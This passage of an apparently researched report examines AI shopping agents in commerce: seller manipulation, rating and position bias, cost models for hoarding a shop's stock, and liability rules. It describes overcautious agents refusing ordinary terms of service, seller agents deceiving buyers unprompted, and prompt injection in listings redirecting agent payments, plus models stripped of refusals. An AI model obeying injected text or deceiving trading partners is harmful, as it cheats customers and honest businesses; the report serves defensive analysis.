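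Agents also made worse decisions when given more options. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, the value customers received fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and only 4% with GPT-4o. Filling a directory with invented businesses, as the FTC alleges Premium Home Service did, might therefore hurt honest firms even if agents never chose the invented ones.

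The researchers also let some businesses put lies in their descriptions, including false awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at competing restaurants. Some businesses used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent. In one such injection, a business claimed that health officials had closed a named competitor.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did badly, and prompt injection often made them send all their payments to the dishonest business. All of these models are more than a year old. Current models may do better, since the stronger models tested mostly resisted, but a customer who uses a cheap or outdated agent may not get that protection.

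### What ratings and badges are worth

Even an agent that ignores hidden instructions must rely on some information to choose a product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models the pages of a mock shop, with eight products in two rows. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges across 500 scenarios for each of eight product types.

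A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the models chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller could suddenly lose sales even if no one had attacked it.

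The researchers' model also gives the effect of a change in rating. If an agent chooses a product with probability *p*, and the rating changes by *d* stars, the new probability is

*p* × e^(*bd*) / (1 − *p* + *p* × e^(*bd*)),

where *b* is the weight the agent gives to ratings. It is about 4.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.3 for GPT-4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last row applies the formula to a fall of 0.3 stars, and the other figures are the researchers' own.

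| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Rating falls by 0.3 stars | 2.5% | 0.9% | 2.2% |

In the earlier extortion example, ten false one-star reviews cut a restaurant's rating by about 0.3 stars. If agents treated restaurants like the products in this test, the restaurant would lose at least three-quarters of its agent customers. This is a rough estimate, because the agents in the test saw only one page and could not read the reviews. An agent that opened the reviews might notice that the ten complaints came from new accounts and had no text.

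### The price of a false claim

Sellers can also influence agents with what they write about their own products. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how large a price increase one added sentence can offset. They showed a model two equivalent products, added a sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The main study covers 113,472 trials with seven models.

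For GPT-4o, a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the "best-selling model" offset a price increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product. A stronger claim, citing "#1" status and 100,000 customers, offset 21.4%, while a recommendation by relevant experts offset 19.8%. The claim "Only a few left in stock" offset 1.6%. Claude Sonnet was less affected, with the strongest sales claim offsetting 8% and the expert recommendation 1.6%.

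The researchers treated every claim as true, so it was reasonable for the models to give the claims weight. But the models couldn't check them, and a dishonest seller could write the same sentence for free. With GPT-4o, a seller who falsely claimed 100,000 customers could charge $30.35 and still win half the time against an equivalent $25 product. By comparison, one fake review of such a product costs $19.37 in He and colleagues' example. A marketplace could stop this lie quite easily because it knows how many units each seller has sold, but claims about experts would be harder to check.

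### Attacking the agent instead of the shop

In the toy example, a rival had to hold 300 toys for a whole weekend to take customers from a shop. If those customers use agents, the rival could instead try to mislead the agents, for example by falsely claiming on its own page that the shop's toy is unsafe. If a fifth of the shop's 240 weekend sales come through agents and the claim prevents half of those sales, the shop loses 24 sales and $480 in profit.

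The shop would struggle to discover why. Its stock would stay on sale, its servers would run normally, and its logs would contain no suspicious accounts or abandoned carts. Signed requests would not help either, because every agent visiting the shop would be working for a genuine customer. The false statement would be on another company's website, so the AI company that runs the agents would have the best chance of noticing it.

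Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which text on a web page led commercial search assistants to promote one seller's products and discredit those of competitors. As more sellers added such text, the assistants recommended every product less often. Each seller therefore has a reason to add it, even though sellers as a group end up worse off.

Sellers can also influence an agent by repetition. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) describes how repeated reviews with no specific details about a product can distort an agent's ranking. Its defence groups reviews by their specific claims, so repeating a claim adds little weight. This should work against copied praise, but less well against reviewers who each invent a different detail.

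Another defence is to let sellers back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant, that goes to the buyer if the claim proves false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents traded goods whose quality only the seller knew. When buyers had only ratings to go by, sellers exploited the weaknesses of the rating system without being told to. Ratings became public only after a delay, so buyers in the early rounds could not see any complaints. Sellers deceived buyers less when they could offer warrants.

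In an invented example, a good lamp sells for $30 and costs $20 to make, while a poor one costs $8. An honest seller earns $10 per lamp, and one who passes off a poor lamp as good earns $22. If sellers put down a $25 deposit on each lamp and a share *c* of cheated buyers claim it, the dishonest seller earns an average of 22 − 25*c* dollars per lamp. This is less than the honest seller's $10 once *c* exceeds 48%.

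People may not bother to file a claim, but an agent could do it for them with little effort. The platform does not have to detect the lie itself, though somebody has to judge the claim. The deposit covers only what sellers say about their own goods, so it would not stop the false statement about the toy.

### Agents as willing tools

Somebody who wants to harm a business can also ask an agent to do it, though the agent may refuse. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Claude Coke* by having agents run companies in a simulated economy, where many of the companies went bankrupt. Financial pressure could change which tools the agents chose, and the options they were offered for recovering their losses were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web. The researchers also tested how readily agents that operate a web browser complete a purchase when the page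 hides its illicit context. In December 2026, they repeated the experiments with 16 newer models, including two "abliterated" models, which are modified to stop refusing requests.

An agent can refuse a request as harmful only if it recognises the harm, which may depend on context it cannot see. A request for 20 five-star reviews of a product that nobody has tried is clearly dishonest, but a request to reserve two airline seats looks the same whether or not the user means to fly. Tests that count refusals of openly harmful requests would therefore provide little evidence about denial of inventory. An AI company could notice if one customer asked for seats on the same flight 1,200 times, unless the customer spread the requests over many accounts.

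Some agents are cautious even about ordinary steps. In the test with real businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, according to Faisal. An agent that always refused would be of little use to someone who needed hundreds of accounts.

None of these experiments or incidents shows an agent carrying out denial of inventory, and several of the experiments could not have shown such behaviour. Agents in Magentic Marketplace can search, send messages, make offers and pay, but they cannot reserve anything. In the mock shop, each trial ended when the agent chose a product. A direct test would put competing agents in a market with limited stock and free temporary holds, tell them to maximise profit, and count how often they held goods they never bought.

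## Which costs fall when agents do the work, and who pays

Even if agents never held stock on their own initiative, someone could pay to have them do it. An attacker's costs are labour, software, accounts, money at risk and the expected penalty. Agents would make some of these much cheaper and leave others almost unchanged.

### Labour

In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) measured the cost of having an AI agent shop online. They built four simulated shops and set tasks that included filling a cart or completing a checkout, sometimes at several shops. The table shows the results for these tasks when the agents used ordinary web pages. The last column is the cost divided by the share of tasks completed.

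| Model | Cost per task | Time | Completed | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.05 | 153 seconds | 53% | $0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | $0.27 | 79 seconds | 100% | $0.27 |
| GPT-5 | $0.35 | 395 seconds | 67% | $0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $0.71 | 189 seconds | 87% | $0.82 |

Other measurements are similar. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), an agent took 205 seconds and cost 15 cents to compare prices and fill a cart. In *Skim* (2026), Wong, Nath and colleagues found that a typical web task cost 20 to 50 cents. A real purchase could cost more, because simulated shops presumably don't try to keep bots out, but newer models could lower the cost.

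A person hired only to click through purchases can cost as little as an agent. Elite Events advertised weekly pay of $100 to $600, which is $2.50 to $15 an hour for a 40-hour week, though its overseas buyers may have earned less. At those rates, a three-minute purchase costs 13 to 75 cents in wages.

Hired buyers spend much of their time waiting for sales to open. According to the FTC, Elite Events bought over 100,000 tickets in about 42,000 transactions, or about 2.4 tickets per transaction. At the advertised pay of $5 a ticket, buyers would earn about $12 per transaction. An agent that cost 27 cents per transaction would save nearly 98% of that, but the $12 also covered the use of some buyers' own names and phone numbers, which an agent cannot supply.

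An agent costs more to run than a script. Wong and colleagues hand-wrote programs for nine lookup tasks, and these cost 18 to 101 times less to run than a general-purpose agent. The difference is probably at least as large for a job as repetitive as renewing a cart. Agents therefore save an attacker money mainly on work that people used to do.

### Skill and speed

Somebody has to write the script and repair it whenever the shop changes its website. In the example from Motoyama and colleagues, a puzzle-solving program cost $10,000 to write, so an attack that earned less than that would lose money. If a model can write such a program for a few dollars, much smaller attacks become worthwhile.

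Skill still has some value. When Wong and colleagues gave an ordinary agent a cheaper model and a simpler way to load pages, its average success fell by 60%. Their own system, which studies each site's layout in advance, cut the typical cost by a factor of only 1.9, far less than the hand-written programs did.

Agents can also respond at any hour. The seat-spinners of May 2022 took an average of 5.3 hours to change their browser details after each new rule. An agent that did so within ten minutes would miss at most one round of half-hour holds instead of about ten. Responding faster helps against defences that try to recognise a browser or a script, but not against a deposit.

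### Accounts and documents

Many sites text a code to anyone opening an account, to check that the person has a real phone. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what suppliers charge to get a fake account past this check. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was 10 cents in the UK, 26 cents in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The worldwide average was 12 cents for an Amazon account and 8 cents for one on Shopify, which hosts online shops. "The costs are absolutely trivial," Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the research, said in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

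But the checks often fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If the buyer also pays for failed checks, at 26 cents each, a working account costs between 29 cents and $1.24. That is far less than the $75 per account that Key Investment Group allegedly made on one Bruce Springsteen concert, the least profitable of the four examined earlier.

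An agent can fill in the sign-up form, but it can save little on a phone number that costs only 26 cents. Governments have more influence over this price than AI does. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Suppliers use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, so such rules raise the cost of attacking all of them. In April 2025, the UK passed a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards for this purpose.

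Accounts with a history cost more than new ones, but their price can fall too. *Most-targeted travel sites face stolen-card tests at 17.6% rate, HUMAN finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the price of stolen logins for one hotel chain's loyalty programme fell from $201 to $40.50. If airline logins cost the same, the 400 accounts needed to hold 150 seats under a limit of three holds a day would cost $16,200 instead of $80,400. The login prices come from HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection, and they do not show that AI caused the fall.

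The effect of AI on identity checks is harder to assess. AI tools can produce convincing pictures, so a site that asks only for a photograph of a passport may become easier to fool. A check against the issuing government's records should be more reliable, because the attacker would still need a real person's passport.

### Money at risk and penalties

Using an agent does not lower the interest rate on borrowed money. Key Investment Group paid about $150 per ticket on average. If it held each ticket for three months and borrowed at 10% a year, it paid $3.75 in interest per ticket, about 14 times the price of using GPT-4.1 for a whole transaction. Agents might still reduce a broker's losses by choosing concerts that are more likely to sell out.

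Thieves avoid this cost by using other people's cards. HUMAN says tests of stolen cards made up 17.6% of checkout requests at the most heavily attacked travel businesses, almost six times the share in 2022. This figure counts attempts, so it does not show how many cards worked.

Using agents could raise or lower a broker's expected penalty. The FTC alleges that Elite Events made more than $3.5 million on tickets to events where it broke the limits, so the $300,000 it had to pay was less than 9% of the alleged profit. Hiring buyers left plenty of evidence, including an email in which more than fifty workers were told to "buy all we can" for one Tate McRae concert. A broker that used agents would have fewer witnesses, but the AI company might keep a complete record of the broker's instructions. The company would have no such record if the broker ran a downloadable model on its own computers.

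### Holding a shop's stock for a week

Suppose a mid-sized shop has 1,000 units of a scarce product and a limit of four per account. A rival wants to keep all of them off sale for a week, so it needs 250 accounts holding units at any one time. Each hold lasts 15 minutes, which means 168,000 holds in total. The rival can use a script maintained by hired staff, the same script maintained by an AI agent, or agents that fill every cart themselves.

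| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a working account | $0.30 | $1.25 | $10 |
| How often the shop closes the accounts | Never | Daily | Every six hours |
| Accounts needed | 250 | 1,750 | 7,000 |
| CAPTCHAs, per thousand | $1 | $2 | $4 |
| Staff to maintain the script | $200 | $1,500 | $8,400 |
| Agent to maintain the script | $34 | $235 | $1,008 |
| Agent to fill one cart | $0.05 | $0.27 | $0.71 |

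The two lower account prices come from the Cambridge figures. The highest is the minimum that Key Investment Group's flyers offered for an account with one early-sale code. The staff work 20 hours at $10 an hour, 60 hours at $25 or 168 hours at $50, and all these figures are invented. The agent checks the script every hour, every 15 minutes or every five minutes. Each check costs 20, 35 or 50 cents, the range that Wong and colleagues found for web tasks. The totals exclude proxies and legal penalties.

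| Method | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script maintained by staff | $443 | $4,024 | $79,072 |
| Script maintained by an agent | $277 | $2,759 | $71,680 |
| Agents filling every cart | $8,643 | $47,884 | $189,952 |

In the middle case, the agent cuts maintenance costs by 84% but the total cost by only 31%, because the accounts cost $2,188 either way. Using agents to fill every cart is by far the most expensive method. Even at a tenth of the price, the carts alone would cost $4,536, three times what the staff cost.

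The price of an account affects the cost of the agent-maintained attack most. Raising it from 30 cents to $10, with everything else at its middle value, increases the total from $1,096 to $18,071. How often the shop closes accounts has the second-largest effect, with totals ranging from $884 to $9,321. Maintenance and CAPTCHAs can each change the total by less than $1,000.

If the shop loses 600 sales at $20 profit each, it loses $12,000 in profit. A rival that picks up half of those sales gains $6,000. The attack is profitable in the low and middle cases and loses money in the high case, whether staff or an agent maintain the script. At Japan's average price of $4.93 per account, the 1,750 accounts alone would cost $8,628, so the attack would lose money in the middle case too.

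With the middle assumptions, the agent makes an otherwise unprofitable attack profitable only if the rival stands to gain between $2,759 and $4,024, or roughly 138 to 201 extra sales. Cheaper maintenance therefore mainly makes smaller targets worth attacking.

A deposit of $1 per item can change the result much more. If the shop returns it as soon as the hold ends, the rival needs only $1,000 and some payment cards. If refunds take three days, the rival needs $288,000, because it pays $4,000 an hour for 72 hours before the first refund. A company with good credit could afford the interest, but the shop would have three days to notice the pattern before refunding anything. An honest shopper who abandoned one item would wait three days for a dollar. The shop would need a cheap way to take small payments, since processing fees could otherwise exceed what the deposits are worth to it.

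### When defenders gain more

Defenders can use AI too. *FP-Agent* (2026) used a test website to compare how agents and people browse, to find traits that a site could use to recognise an agent. The payment processor Worldpay says its detection system already identifies purchases by agents. In *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers*, the law firm Hogan Lovells warns against relying on such systems, because attackers will imitate whatever passes as human. It recommends limits on each device, payment card and agent provider as well as on each account.

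A platform can also see all its customers' accounts at once and change the rules of sale for everyone overnight, which an attacker cannot do. A new puzzle or browser check helps less, because it takes only some skill and labour to get past, and agents make both cheaper. A deposit, a stricter identity check or a lottery with verified winners helps more, because it forces the attacker to spend money or find real people, and an agent is little help with either.

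Reviewing accounts one by one may cost the shop more than it costs the attacker, because the shop does not know which accounts are hostile. If it has 2,000 active accounts, having an agent check them all at 35 cents each costs $700, while the rival would pay $312.50 to replace the 250 hostile ones. Checking only those 250 would cost $87.50. The full review may still be worthwhile for a shop losing $12,000 a week, and the shop would spend much less if it reviewed only the accounts that have held stock for longest without buying.

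Some improvements for honest customers also help attackers. Steiner and colleagues let GPT-4.1 search a prepared index of products and fill carts through a direct software connection. It completed 87% of the cart and checkout tasks at 2 cents each, compared with 27 cents through web pages. At the lower price, filling every cart in the middle case would cost $3,360 instead of $45,360. A shop that offers such a connection should ask for a payment card or a verified account before it reserves anything.

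Small sellers are at a disadvantage to large platforms. A platform that spends $5 million a year on protection and handles 100 million orders pays five cents an order. A shop that spends $10,000 on 20,000 orders pays 50 cents, and has much less data for learning to recognize attacks. Attackers who give up on the platform may also turn to the shop. The shop can narrow the gap by using a hosting company that protects many sellers, but the hosting company needs a reason to act, and the FTC alleges that Ticketmaster had a financial reason not to.

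### How the losses spread

When a customer disputes a card payment, the bank can take the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. Suppose a shop pays $80 for a product, sells it for $100 and never gets it back after a chargeback. If its payment processor also charges a $15 fee, the shop loses $95, or the profit on almost five ordinary sales. If this happens to one order in 100, the shop has to charge each of its other customers about 96 cents more to recover the loss. If competitors have fewer chargebacks, the shop may not be able to raise its price, and the owner pays instead.

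Hogan Lovells expects agents to make refund fraud easier to repeat, because an agent can keep buying things, complaining and asking for refunds. A customer could also falsely claim that an agent bought something without permission. The firm gives no figures for either problem. Goodwin, another law firm, writes in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that a shop with too many chargebacks can face penalties from its payment processor or lose its account. A small shop that can no longer take cards may have to close, so a few dishonest customers can harm it far more than they could harm Amazon.

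Stricter checks put part of the burden on honest customers. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes how an agent can fail the security check that banks run on online card payments. The system detects a data-centre address and no typing, so it requires a code sent by text message. The agent cannot receive the code, and the purchase fails. The agent's owner loses time and perhaps a good price, and the shop loses the sale.

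People who had no part in the purchase can also lose money, as drivers did when rivals placed fake orders and musicians did when fake streams diluted their royalties. Neither group could recover its losses by disputing a charge, because neither had been charged.

### Who is liable for an agent's order

In an example from FBT Gibbons, a customer asks an agent to buy a replacement filter, and it buys the wrong one at double the price. In the United States, the shop can generally treat that order as the customer's own. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which covers contracts that software forms on a person's behalf, and agency law, which attributes an agent's acts to the person who authorized it.

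Who bears the loss then depends largely on how the customer paid. The table summarises the accounts that Goodwin and FBT Gibbons give.

| Payment | Position in the United States | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or transfer from a consumer's account | Giving the agent access counts as authorisation, even if it exceeds its instructions | Customer |
| Consumer credit card | The customer can dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed | Shop |
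| Business payment order or wire transfer | The payment generally stands if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith | Paying business |
| Stablecoin, a digital token tied to a currency | The customer has no standard right to reverse the payment | Customer |

The credit card rule protects customers best but also encourages abuse. Goodwin warns that a customer who merely dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to say it was not what they agreed to buy.

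Card networks add their own rules. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, check the customer's instructions and keep records. FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's main rulebook contained provisions on agents by April 2026, while Mastercard's public rules did not. TinyFish, which sells web agents, quotes a Visa rule under which cardholders are responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". But Visa says purchases without a human present still need new liability frameworks.

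The shop usually has to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) notes that this is harder when an agent placed the order, and predicts that shops without a reliable way to prove authorisation will fall back on tools that block agents. A bank may also see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

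Signed mandates would settle the clearest disputes but not all of them. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight that leaves the traveller an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every instruction the traveller gave, but the traveller will probably miss the second flight. Existing statutes don't specify whether the traveller or the company that provides the agent should pay, so a court would have to look at what each party said and recorded.

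Many large merchants are adopting agents before these questions are settled. A survey by Ravelin, which sells fraud prevention, found that 44% of large merchants had begun connecting their systems to shopping agents and another 32% planned to do so within six months (reported by Rolfe in *Agentic commerce boom creates new risks for merchants*).

The payment rules don't help a shop when an agent holds its stock and never buys it. There is no payment to dispute, so the shop bears the whole loss unless it can identify the attacker and sue.

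### Moving the cost to the operator or developer

The operator is the company that runs the agent for customers, and the developer is the company that trained the model, though one company may do both. One way to make the operator pay is by contract. Goodwin says that large merchants can require operators to cover disputes over what an agent was allowed to buy, but that smaller merchants seldom have the bargaining power. If operators then recover the cost through fees charged to every merchant, small merchants could pay for the large ones' protection.

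A card network could give small shops the same protection by sending the chargeback to the agent's registered operator when the agent breaks its signed instructions. The operator would then have a reason to improve the agent, and it holds the records needed to settle the dispute. But the operator might also ask customers to approve more purchases, which would make the agent less convenient.

Card issuers can also bear the cost. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes planned cover for eligible American cardholders when a registered agent does not follow an instruction the cardholder approved. The customer must first try to return the goods, and claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" hotel. The cover would not compensate shops for the time their stock was off sale.

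A law or an industry agreement could charge operators directly for held stock. Suppose operators had to pay a shop five cents for each cart that an agent abandoned. An agent that filled carts at ten shops and bought from one would cost its operator 45 cents in fees, more than a whole cart or checkout task cost with GPT-4.1. The operator would soon look for a way to compare prices without reserving anything. The fee should apply only where the full price was available beforehand. Otherwise, shops could hide delivery charges until checkout and collect the fee when agents left.

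Making the developer liable is harder to justify in most of these cases. A developer can train a model to refuse openly dishonest requests, but if another company runs the model, the developer may never see that one customer has filled 168,000 carts. Liability for every misuse could push developers to make their models refuse harmless shopping requests. Developer liability makes more sense where the model itself causes the harm, for example by opening false accounts when its user asked only for tickets.

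Rules for operators work only if there is an operator to charge. An attacker who runs a downloadable model at home would not register with a card network or pay for abandoned carts, so shops would still need deposits or limits for every customer.
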